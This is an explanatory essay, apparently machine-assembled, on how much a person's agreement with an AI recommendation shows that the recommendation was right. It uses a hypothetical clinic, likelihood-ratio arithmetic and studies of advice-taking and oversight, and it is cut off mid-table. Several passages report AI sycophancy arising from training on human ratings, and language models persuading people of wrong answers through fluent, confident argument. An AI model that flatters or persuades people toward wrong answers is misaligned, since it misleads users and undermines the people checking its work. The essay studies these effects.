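# Is human agreement after deliberation evidence that an AI's recommendation was correct?

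## What the question asks and how people come to agree with an AI

AI systems make recommendations such as diagnoses, prescriptions and answers to legal questions, and a person often has to approve them before anyone acts on them. When that person agrees after thinking it over, developers and regulators tend to treat the agreement as evidence in the AI's favour. Research in several fields is relevant to how much weight that evidence deserves. Psychologists study how people take advice, philosophers study when a layperson may trust an expert, and AI safety researchers work on "scalable oversight", ways for people to check systems that know more than they do.

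In a hypothetical clinic, an AI reads each patient's record and proposes one diagnosis, and a doctor then decides. One patient has been coughing for two months, and the AI proposes tuberculosis. The doctor reads the notes, looks at the chest X-ray, asks the AI a question or two, and after ten minutes enters tuberculosis as her own diagnosis. The clinic's director later sees in the log that the two diagnoses match and that the doctor took ten minutes. The director already knew that this AI is right in about nine cases out of ten. How much more confident, if at all, should the doctor's agreement make the director that this patient has tuberculosis?

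The recommendation is the AI's diagnosis. Deliberation is whatever the doctor does between seeing it and giving her final answer, such as reflecting, looking things up, questioning the AI, or talking to a colleague. Agreement means only that her final answer matches the AI's recommendation. To find out whether that answer was right, the director needs an answer key that depends on neither the AI nor the doctors under test. For tuberculosis, a laboratory culture can provide it, though it takes weeks. If the director used the doctors' own final diagnoses as the key, every agreement would count as correct by definition.

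Real answer keys are often incomplete. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) approximated clinical work by having 70 US physicians go through written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4, at roughly ten to twelve minutes a case. Only the final diagnosis had a known right answer. Physician graders judged the other answers, such as which tests to order next, for themselves, without knowing whose answers they were reading. Ethical judgements and life choices may have no answer key at all, which makes misplaced reliance harder to detect, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*.

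### Where agreement already serves as evidence

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run a pilot in Utah in which its AI handles renewals of existing prescriptions. During the first phase, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) presents this review as a safeguard, in reply to a medical board worried about refills without clinical oversight. TechTarget reported that the state has published data showing that the reviewing clinicians agreed with the AI in most cases. Their approvals now also serve as early evidence that the system works.

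Reviewers agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, that the sample was small, and that the state has begun an independent review. ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* adds that agreement rose to 97% after a second physician's review. This increase may not corroborate the first result, because the state's description of the process says that disagreements go on to further review but does not mention a second look at approvals. If the 97% comes from that procedure, the second review could only have raised the figure.

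Agreement also helped get the pilot started. Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic had given regulators a comparison of its AI's treatment plans with those of physicians in 500 urgent care cases, which showed a 99.2% match, and that Utah officials said this analysis helped inform their decision to proceed. The value of such a match as evidence depends heavily on whether the physicians had seen the AI's plans before writing their own.

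Human approval also matters in AI development, because many companies train language models partly on human ratings, rewarding the outputs that evaluators prefer. Everett and colleagues note that researchers have linked this training to sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with and flatter their users, since raters may score both highly. Scalable oversight uses evaluations as feedback in a similar way. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, describe its aim as getting a weaker judge to evaluate a stronger system well enough that this feedback makes the system more aligned. If the judge's approval depends mostly on how convincing the system is, the feedback will reward the system for being convincing.

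Some evidence suggests that onlookers may read too much into agreement in general. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice broken down by the kinds of input behind it. Participants relied on the advice more when the parts agreed, although agreement did not indicate whether the AI was correct. The paper also cites earlier research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation, even after hearing that only independent support should count.

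### The routes to agreement

The doctor in the clinic could have arrived at "tuberculosis" in several ways:

- She already held the answer. She read "night sweats" in the notes and thought of tuberculosis before she looked at the AI's diagnosis.
- Insight: she suspected ordinary pneumonia, the AI pointed out that two courses of antibiotics had failed, and on rereading the notes she sees for herself that pneumonia does not fit.
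- Deference: the AI is usually right and twelve patients are waiting, so she accepts its diagnosis without judging the reasons.
- Anchoring: she saw the word "tuberculosis" before she saw the X-ray, and a faint shadow that she would otherwise have passed over now looks like an infection.
- Persuasion: the AI made a confident, well-organised case that changed her mind, and it could have done the same with an equally polished case for another disease.

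Real agreements will often mix these, and the log entry is identical in all five cases.

The first route is probably common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes, and found that people's own answers differed from the AI's in only about a third of cases. So a large part of any high agreement rate may come from people who would have given the same answer without the advice. Their agreement is some evidence that the AI was right, since they reached the answer separately, but people and AI systems also tend to make mistakes on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, a second person, also working without the AI's advice, broke the tie. The second person rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time.

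One of Recchia and colleagues' participants, stuck on a legal question, deferred to the AI and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". That answer was wrong. People can also defer for reasons unrelated to the case. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who go against an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI regardless of what an X-ray shows.

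Anchoring can run in either direction. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI's answer has more influence on physicians who see it before forming their own, and they also found that physicians' answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first, and 48% of the time when it was given the physician's list first. When the AI has seen a doctor's diagnoses, its agreement with her may therefore only repeat her own opinion.

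Insight and persuasion are the hardest pair to tell apart, possibly even for the person concerned. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that in moral-judgement experiments, an AI's answers had little influence on their own, but answers with reasons drew about as much conformity as a human majority did. The paper suggests that the reasons may have produced an illusion of understanding. If so, asking the doctor whether the AI's argument made sense to her will not show whether she gained insight or was persuaded, because a persuaded doctor could sincerely answer yes.

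### Deference can be reasonable and add nothing

People discussing human review often confuse three questions: whether the doctor was reasonable to agree, whether she and the AI do better together than either does alone, and whether her agreement gives the director any further evidence about the diagnosis. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to another is no.

Philosophers have a fairly strong argument, based on track records, that deferring is reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes it this way. If a source reliably outperforms you, you are most likely to reach a true belief by adopting its verdict in place of your own reasons, and adding your own evidence risks making you less accurate. Lange thinks this goes too far for AI, partly because AI systems give few signs of when they are failing, and instead argues for treating the AI's output as a weighty reason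 alongside your own. You would still defer by default, but not when the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI, when the AI shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when you have evidence that the AI plausibly did not consider. In the clinic, the last condition would apply if the patient mentioned a new blood-pressure drug that often causes coughing and that nobody had entered in the record.

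Comparing scores shows whether a person and an AI do better together. Physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted physicians' scores. An essay in the medical journal JAMA, summarised by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it also beats the combination. But a good joint score does not show that people checked the AI's answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential experiment in which people working with a language model had outscored both the model and unaided people. They suggest that much of the gain on the factual questions may have come from people simply answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

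Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, but a follower's agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe the guru. The same is true of a follower who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, if he is just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In Bayesian terms, the effect of agreement on the outsider's belief depends on the likelihood ratio. For an AI's recommendation, this is how often people agree when the recommendation is right divided by how often they agree when it is wrong. The ratio for a non-discriminating reflector is 1, so his agreement should not change the outsider's belief.

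Some invented numbers show how much the answers to the three questions can differ. Suppose the clinic's AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor working alone would be right in 75. If she signs every AI diagnosis, she is right in 90. The track-record argument supports this policy, and it greatly improves on her own work. But the director learns nothing from her signatures beyond what the AI's record already showed, because she signed the ten wrong diagnoses too.

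A more stubborn colleague accepts 72 of the 90 right recommendations and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Even if he finds the correct diagnosis every time he rejects a wrong one, he is right in only 78 cases, while the AI alone is right in 90. But of the 76 recommendations he accepts, 72 are right, or about 95%. So although he lowers the clinic's accuracy, his agreement gives the director evidence that a recommendation is right, which the first doctor's agreement could not.

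On Goldman's account, agreement has value because the second person could have avoided the error if the first had made one. She might have reached the answer independently, like the doctor who thought of tuberculosis unprompted. Or she might have listened to the reasons, raised objections that the first person had never considered, and found that those objections failed. This second way is roughly what insight means here. Agreement from Lange's cautious user can have some of this value too. It indicates that none of her reasons for holding back applied, which is informative to the extent that those reasons apply more often when the AI is wrong.

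### Whether thinking it over filters out bad advice

Most people who treat considered agreement as evidence assume, at least implicitly, that reflection filters out bad arguments. This is plausible because a false diagnosis must conflict with a test result, the timing of the symptoms, another part of the AI's explanation or something else, and each question the doctor asks is another chance to notice the conflict. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in their transcripts for *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where AI advisers had trouble defending some incorrect positions coherently. Debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides, depends on true arguments having a systematic advantage with the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026)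 suggests that true arguments can have this advantage when the judges are human.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently fluent adviser can persuade people of almost any answer. Goldman warned that quickness and smoothness are poor signs of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too. Language models have them by default, and Ibrahim and colleagues observe that these models state fabrications as confidently as facts. The main result from Jones and colleagues also lends support to this view. Their participants discussed reasoning questions with an AI for up to five minutes at a time. When participants got no feedback on the right answers, an assistant that had argued for the wrong answer in every earlier round still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always argued for the right answer.

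A defender of reflection can fairly reply that the researchers had picked hard questions. Average accuracy in a preliminary test was 47%, about what guessing would give on two-option questions, so participants had little knowledge to help them tell true positions from false ones. True positions did have an advantage when participants were already confident in their initial answers, which fits this reply. But wrong AI advice can mislead even trained doctors, who should be better placed to judge it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with physicians recruited in Pakistan. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and those whose AI advice contained deliberately inserted errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice did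 not.

Lower scores show that the physicians accepted some of the errors, but not that they accepted bad advice as readily as good. The director would need to know that they did before dismissing their agreement altogether. The dispute is over how much the acceptance rates for good and bad advice differ, and the clinic can't calculate that from its log without a record of which recommendations were correct.

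## Calculating how much an agreement is worth

Suppose the director obtains such a record for 100 of the clinic's harder cases, in which laboratory results later confirmed what each patient had. The AI was right in 80 of them, somewhat below its usual nine in ten. The doctors agreed with 76 of the 80 right diagnoses and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. These counts are all the director needs to calculate how much a doctor's agreement should raise confidence in a diagnosis, using the same method that medicine already uses to interpret laboratory tests.

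### The rule and the clinic's numbers

The arithmetic is simplest in odds: the probability that a recommendation is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. For an AI that is right in 80 cases out of 100, the odds are 80/20, or 4. When a person agrees, the director multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agree | right) / P(agree | wrong)

Here P(agree | right) means the probability that people agree, given that the recommendation is right. The rule comes from Bayes' theorem, which gives one expression for each possibility:

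P(right | agree) = P(agree | right) × P(right) / P(agree)

P(wrong | agree) = P(agree | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(agree)

Dividing the first line by the second gives the odds after agreement. P(agree), the overall agreement rate, stands in both lines and cancels.

The doctors at the clinic accepted 76 of the 80 right diagnoses (95%) and 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70%). The ratio of these rates is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, so agreement raises the odds that a diagnosis is right from 4:1 to about 5.4:1. This raises the probability from 80% to about 84%. Counting cases gives the same answer, since the doctors agreed with the AI 90 times and 76 of those diagnoses were right.

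Disagreement also has a likelihood ratio. The doctors reject 5% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones, so the ratio is about 0.17. Disagreement therefore lowers the odds that the AI was right from 4 to 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. Counting gives the same result, since four of the ten diagnoses that the doctors rejected were right.

For comparison, *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) works through the case of an 80-year-old man whose chance of prostate cancer is also 80% before any test. A positive result on the usual blood test has a likelihood ratio of 10.3, which raises his odds from 4 to about 41 and his probability to 98%. The doctors' agreement is a far weaker test of the AI's diagnoses, with a likelihood ratio of 1.36. A doctor who signs everything would have a ratio of 1, which *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes as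 having no diagnostic value, and 1.36 is not far above that.

Agreement raised the director's estimate by about 4 points, and disagreement lowered it by 40. Over all 100 cases, the estimates have to average out to the 80% the director started with, so the 90 small rises must balance the 10 large falls. In any setting where people agree most of the time, a single agreement can't raise confidence by much, however carefully they think.

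### Why a 90% agreement rate is not enough

From the log alone, the director could have learned that the doctors agreed in 90 cases out of 100, but many groups of doctors could produce that rate with the same AI. A discerning group might accept all 80 right diagnoses and 10 of the wrong ones. Its ratio would be 2, and its agreement would raise the probability to 89%. Another group might accept 72 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones, which is 90% of each. Its ratio would be 1, so its agreement would not be evidence either way. A third group might accept 70 right diagnoses and all 20 wrong ones, perhaps because the AI makes the mistakes that doctors find most natural. When these doctors agree, the director should lower the probability slightly, to 78%.

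So even a director who knows the AI's accuracy can't tell from the agreement rate whether agreement makes a recommendation more or less likely to be correct. But the rate does limit how much agreement can raise that likelihood. If doctors accept 99 of 100 diagnoses from an AI that is right in 80, at most 80 of those 99 are right, so agreement can raise the probability that a diagnosis is right from 80% to at most 81%. When reviewers accept nearly every recommendation, they do little to separate the good ones from the bad.

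The rate is also a poor measure of the AI's overall accuracy. If the doctors still accepted 95% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones, a faulty update that cut the AI's accuracy from 80% to 40% would lower the agreement rate only from 90% to 80%. A director watching the log might attribute that drop to a series of difficult patients. Likewise, the 91% agreement rate from Doctronic's prescription pilot in Utah is compatible with a wide range of error rates unless we also know how often the reviewers approve renewals they should have refused.

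### People who asked an AI and followed it

To measure a likelihood ratio, experimenters need to know which recommendations were wrong, and the simplest way is to control the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the tempting answer is ten.

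In their first experiment, 121 people attempted seven such puzzles alone, and 238 attempted them with a GPT-4o chatbot available beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others, at random, always with a short rationale. People could choose whether to consult it, and they did so on slightly more than half the puzzles.

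When they did consult it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave don't calculate likelihood ratios, but these rates give about 1.16 for agreement (92.7/79.8) and 0.36 for refusal (7.3/20.2). If the clinic's doctors behaved like this, agreement would raise the director's 80% only to 82%, while refusal would lower it to 59%.

A refusal is evidence against the AI's answer, but not evidence that the person's replacement is correct. Across the three experiments, when people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73% of the time, replaced it with the right answer 20% of the time, and replaced it with a different wrong answer 7% of the time. So roughly a quarter of the justified refusals still ended in a wrong answer.

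In the second experiment, 485 people solved puzzles with or without a 30-second limit. In the third, 450 people either worked as before or received two incentives to be careful: 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and immediate feedback on whether each answer was right.

| Group in Shaw and Nave's experiments | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio for agreement | Ratio for refusal |
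|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.08 | 0.78 |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 | 1.18 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 | 0.18 |

Under time pressure the ratio fell below 1, meaning people followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice. I wouldn't read much into that row, because the difference between the two time conditions was not statistically significant.

 

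Payment and feedback had a much clearer effect. People still followed nearly all the right advice, but they now refused 42% of the wrong advice instead of 20%. Agreement, with a ratio of 1.60, would raise the director's 80% to 86%, and refusal, with a ratio of 0.18, would lower it to 42%. Because everyone in that group received both payment and feedback, we can't tell from the experiment which one helped. Feedback may explain much of the effect, since it let people discover within a few puzzles that the chatbot was often wrong. A clinic that waits weeks for a laboratory culture can't easily give its doctors such quick feedback.

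Two features of the design probably lowered the ratios. The chatbot's wrong answer was always the one people were already inclined to give, so intuition gave them little reason to doubt it. The follow rates also cover only the puzzles on which people chose to ask the chatbot, which may be the ones they found hardest. At the clinic, by contrast, every doctor sees the AI's diagnosis, including doctors who already know the answer.

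Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answers "cognitive surrender", but add that it is not inherently irrational, because deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy. In their study, people working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The chatbot was right about half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored around 50%, a little better than the average person alone. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, or about 51% on average. Following the chatbot did not lower their overall accuracy, but an onlooker could learn very little from their agreement with it.

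An onlooker also couldn't have relied on people's confidence to tell good advice from bad. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot reported 77% confidence, compared with 65% for those without it. More confident answers were more often correct, but in the third experiment people were about as confident when the chatbot's advice was wrong as when it was right.

### When the AI argues for its answer

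In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people had to discuss each question before answering, which is closer to deliberation than the puzzle-solvers' task, where they could take the chatbot's answer and move on. The 888 participants, all in the United States, took a quiz of ten questions with two options each. Some questions tested general knowledge, and some paired the true answer with an invented one, such as a choice between the Incan civilisation and the fictitious "Shiamesh". Others asked for forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer on a given day two weeks later.

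Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a random draw determined whether the persuader argued for the right answer or the wrong one. Both sides were asked to write at least two messages. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus. Quiz takers knew that their partner's input might not be helpful, but not whether the partner was arguing for the right answer.

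People working alone answered 70.2% of the questions correctly. If a quiz taker hasn't seen a recommendation, her answer matches a correct one whenever she is right, which is 70.2% of the time. Because there are only two options, her answer matches a wrong recommendation whenever she is wrong, which is 29.8% of the time. The likelihood ratio for a match is therefore 0.702/0.298, or 2.36.

After talking with Claude, people answered correctly 82.4% of the time when it had argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it had argued for the wrong one. In the second case, they must have accepted the wrong answer the other 44.9% of the time, so the ratio for agreement is 0.824/0.449, or about 1.84. Agreement after the conversation was therefore weaker evidence than a match with the person's unaided answer. In the clinic example, a match with an unaided answer would raise 80% to 90%, while agreement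 after a conversation would raise it to 88%.

The difference is modest, but it appeared again in a follow-up study that used another language model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with financial questions and conspiracy theories.

| Condition in Liu and colleagues' studies | Final answer matched a right recommendation | Final answer matched a wrong recommendation | Ratio for agreement | Ratio for refusal |
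|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, alone | 70.2% | 29.8% | 2.36 | 0.42 |
| First study, human persuader | 78.0% | 37.6% | 2.07 | 0.35 |
| First study, Claude | 82.4% | 44.9% | 1.84 | 0.32 |
| Follow-up, alone | 75.3% | 24.7% | 3.05 | 0.33 |
| Follow-up, DeepSeek | 83.6% | 42.2% | 1.98 | 0.28 |

Talking with Claude did not make people much worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations was 40 points when they answered alone and 37 points after the conversation. But they accepted both kinds more readily after talking with Claude. The effect is similar to lowering a laboratory test's cut-off for a positive result, which, as Habibzadeh explains, detects more sick people but also produces more false positives. A positive result is then weaker evidence of disease, and a negative result is stronger evidence of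 its absence. Likewise, a quiz taker who rejected Claude's answer after hearing its argument gave stronger evidence against that answer than one who had answered differently alone. With DeepSeek, the gap shrank from 51 points to 41, so people in that study also seem to have become somewhat worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

Claude's style may help explain why both rates rose. It typically wrote about 70 words in a chat, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often. In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that these words partly accounted for its advantage over humans. An AI can use them just as easily when its answer is wrong.

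All of these ratios come from the paper's accuracy figures. The paper also reports compliance, meaning how often people chose the answer that the persuader argued for. Compliance was 88.6% for right answers and 45.7% for wrong ones, which would give a ratio of 1.94. The two sets of figures differ because nobody knew the true answers to the forecasts during the experiment. For those, the compliance figures count a continuation of the recent trend as the "right" answer, while the accuracy figures use what actually happened. The accuracy figures suit this comparison better because the score for people working alone uses the same method.

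Leaving out the forecasts removes the problem. People then complied with Claude 94.0% of the time when its answer was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, a ratio of 2.35. This is higher than the ratio with forecasts included, but people working alone scored roughly 80% on the remaining questions, which implies a ratio of about 4. On questions with known answers, the conversation therefore apparently weakened agreement as evidence more than one would infer from the headline figures.

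Unaided answers were valuable in this quiz because people knew a fair amount, but they may not always be worth more. On Shaw and Nave's puzzles, people working alone were wrong more often than right, so a match between an unaided answer and the chatbot's might have been worth nothing.

### How far a measured ratio carries over

The director can't use 1.16 or 1.84 for the clinic, because a likelihood ratio describes how particular people respond to a particular AI on particular cases, and it can change if any of these change. Habibzadeh similarly points out that a laboratory test's measured performance depends on which patients are chosen and which reference standard the test is checked against.

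Even the clinic's own ratio of 1.36 is an average over dissimilar cases. Suppose that 50 of the 100 cases were fairly easy, and that the AI was right in 49 of them. The doctors accepted all 49 and rejected the one error. In the other 50 cases, which were harder, the AI was right 31 times, and the doctors accepted 27 of the right diagnoses and 14 of the 19 wrong ones. The totals are the same as before, but every accepted diagnosis in the easy group was right, while agreement in the hard group raised the probability that the AI was right only from 62% to 66%. If the director uses the ratio mainly for hard cases, the overall figure of 84% will be far too high.

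The ratio also depends on who the reviewers are. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the odds of following wrong advice were about three and a half times as high for people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher, and about a quarter as high for people who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test. A clinic that measured the ratio with its most sceptical doctors could not assume it held for the rest.

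People's responses to an AI also change with experience. Over the ten questions in Liu and colleagues' study, acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while acceptance of its right answers did not fall significantly. Based on the compliance figures, the ratio would have risen from roughly 1.7 on the first question to 2.3 on the last. Quiz takers seem to have noticed that Claude was sometimes confidently wrong, but they had many chances to notice because it argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

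Doctors who work with a good AI would see errors much less often, and it isn't clear how that would affect the ratio. They might become less watchful and accept nearly everything, so a more accurate AI could make their agreement less informative. Experiments with very unreliable advice can't settle this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), for example, used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and it leaves open whether the effect would be as large if the advice were usually right. Medical testing offers a loose parallel. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which tests wrongly flagged a larger share of healthy people (lower specificity) where the disease was more common.

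Finally, the clinic's ratio comes from a small sample. *Compbdt*, which presents software for comparing diagnostic tests, treats a likelihood ratio as a ratio of two independent proportions, and *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* gives a standard approximation for the uncertainty in such a ratio. For the clinic, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is:

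√(1/76 − 1/80 + 1/14 − 1/20) ≈ 0.149

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.01 to 1.82. If the AI's accuracy is taken as exactly 80%, a doctor's agreement could raise the probability to between just over 80% and about 88%, so the director can't rule out that agreement is worth almost nothing as evidence. The estimate for disagreement is even less precise because it rests on ten cases. The 40% could be as low as 17% or as high as 68%, though even 68% is well below 80%. The formula also assumes that each decision is independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger if a few doctors handled most of the cases.

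Nearly all the uncertainty about how much agreement is worth comes from having only 20 wrong diagnoses. Adding hundreds of cases in which the AI was right would hardly narrow the interval. The director needs more cases in which it was wrong, but these accumulate slowly when the AI errs once in ten cases, which is one reason experimenters often plant errors.

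## Recording people's own answers before they see the recommendation

The clinic's log doesn't show which doctors would have made the AI's diagnosis anyway and which changed their minds because of it, and these two kinds of agreement may deserve very different weight. The simplest remedy is to have each doctor enter a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Psychologists have long used this method to study how people take advice from one another.

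### How far people move towards advice

In the judge-advisor design, a person (the "judge") gives a first answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used it with 30 undergraduates, who estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw the questions again, this time with their own estimate next to one from another student. In Yaniv's sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the student's own estimate is 1905 and the adviser's is 1830. The weight of advice is the fraction of that distance the student then travels:

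weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A student who settles on 1890 has moved 15 of the 75 years toward the advice, so the weight is (1890 − 1905)/(1830 − 1905) = 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The formula makes sense only when the final answer lies between her first answer and the advice, as it did more than 95% of the time.

The average weight people gave the advice was 0.27, although the advisers were about as accurate as the people they advised. Yaniv calculated that 0.44 would have been best. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky cite an earlier experiment by Harvey and Fischer in which people moved 20–30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Psychologists call this discounting. Even so, the advice cut the average error of Yaniv's students from 56 years to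 45, and giving it more weight would have reduced the error only slightly further.

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer but not the adviser's. He also found that the more accurate half of the students gave advice less weight (0.20) than the less accurate half did (0.33), which fits this explanation because people who know more can presumably think of more support for what they already believe. An AI that explains its diagnosis supplies the reasons that Yaniv's advisers left out, so doctors may discount its advice less than the students discounted a date given without reasons.

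Discounting alone doesn't make a person's agreement informative, since someone could discount good and bad advice equally. Yaniv tested this with 76 people. A computer generated the advice by adding years to each person's own estimate of an event's date or subtracting them, so that half the advice pointed towards the truth and half pointed away. Averaged across his conditions, people moved about 34% of the way towards the helpful advice and 28% towards the unhelpful advice. This small but real difference probably came from what they half-remembered about the events, since they had no arguments to evaluate and no feedback.

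People also respond to an adviser's record. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that advisers gain a reputation quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to win. This suggests that one memorable mistake by the AI could make doctors at the clinic more reluctant to accept its proposals, including correct diagnoses.

### Measuring reliance when answers are right or wrong

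The weight of advice, which measures how far a person's estimate moves toward the advice, doesn't suit diagnosis, because no diagnosis lies halfway between pneumonia and tuberculosis. A doctor who first wrote "pneumonia" either keeps her answer or switches to the AI's, and whether that helped depends on which answer was correct.

| First answer | AI's recommendation | If the person keeps the first answer | If the person switches to the AI's |
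|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Misses a correction | Accepts a correction |
| Right | Wrong | Resists an error | Accepts an error |
| Same as the AI's | Right or wrong | Agrees without switching | No switch is possible |

Only disagreements reveal how someone uses advice. When the first answer already matches the AI's, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement. They use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues proposed for the remaining cases:

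relative AI reliance = corrections accepted / cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = errors resisted / cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Someone who uses advice perfectly scores 1 on both. Someone who always switches scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never switches gets the reverse, so neither number means much without the other. Dividing relative AI reliance by one minus relative self-reliance gives the likelihood ratio for a switch.

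Researchers who study reliance on AI usually ask people for their own answers before showing them the AI's recommendation. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them asked for a first answer. Eight also reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis note that neither rate shows whether the AI was right when people followed it.

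To see how much an agreement rate can leave out, suppose two groups of doctors each record first answers for 100 cases. Both groups then match the director's existing totals, agreeing with 76 of 80 right recommendations and 14 of 20 wrong ones. For simplicity, we assume that doctors never abandon a first answer that matches the AI's recommendation, and that a first answer that differs from a wrong recommendation is right.

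| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched a right recommendation | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| First answer matched a wrong recommendation | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Corrections accepted (relative AI reliance) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Errors resisted (relative self-reliance) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 6 of 16 (38%) |
| Final agreement with right recommendations | 76 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
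| Final agreement with wrong recommendations | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Right before seeing the AI's diagnosis | 72 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Right at the end | 82 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

The AI's recommendations led group A to give ten more right answers and group B to give six fewer. But the two groups have the same agreement rates and final accuracy, so a director who recorded only final answers would see no difference between them.

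First answers also let the director estimate how likely the AI is to be right depending on whether the doctor agreed from the start or switched, instead of using 84% for every agreement. In group A, the AI was right in 60 of the 68 cases (88%) in which the doctor had already reached the same diagnosis, and in 16 of the 22 (73%) in which the doctor switched. In group B, it was right in 72 of 76 (95%) and 4 of 14 (29%). When a doctor in group B switches to the AI's diagnosis, the director therefore has reason to suspect that the doctor's first diagnosis was correct.

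The two standard measures leave out cases in which the doctor's first answer and the AI's recommendation are both wrong. For example, a doctor might first write "bronchitis" and then switch to the AI's "tuberculosis" when the patient has lung cancer. Because her first answer was also wrong, the measures don't count her switch as either resisting or accepting an error. But she still agreed with a wrong recommendation, so a clinic director who wants to know how often a switch to the AI's answer is correct should include these cases.

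### What happens when the recommendation comes first

If the doctor sees the AI's answer, "tuberculosis", before forming her own view, nobody can fill in the table above, and the answer may also pull her judgment towards it. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), is a well-known medical demonstration of this effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

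| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
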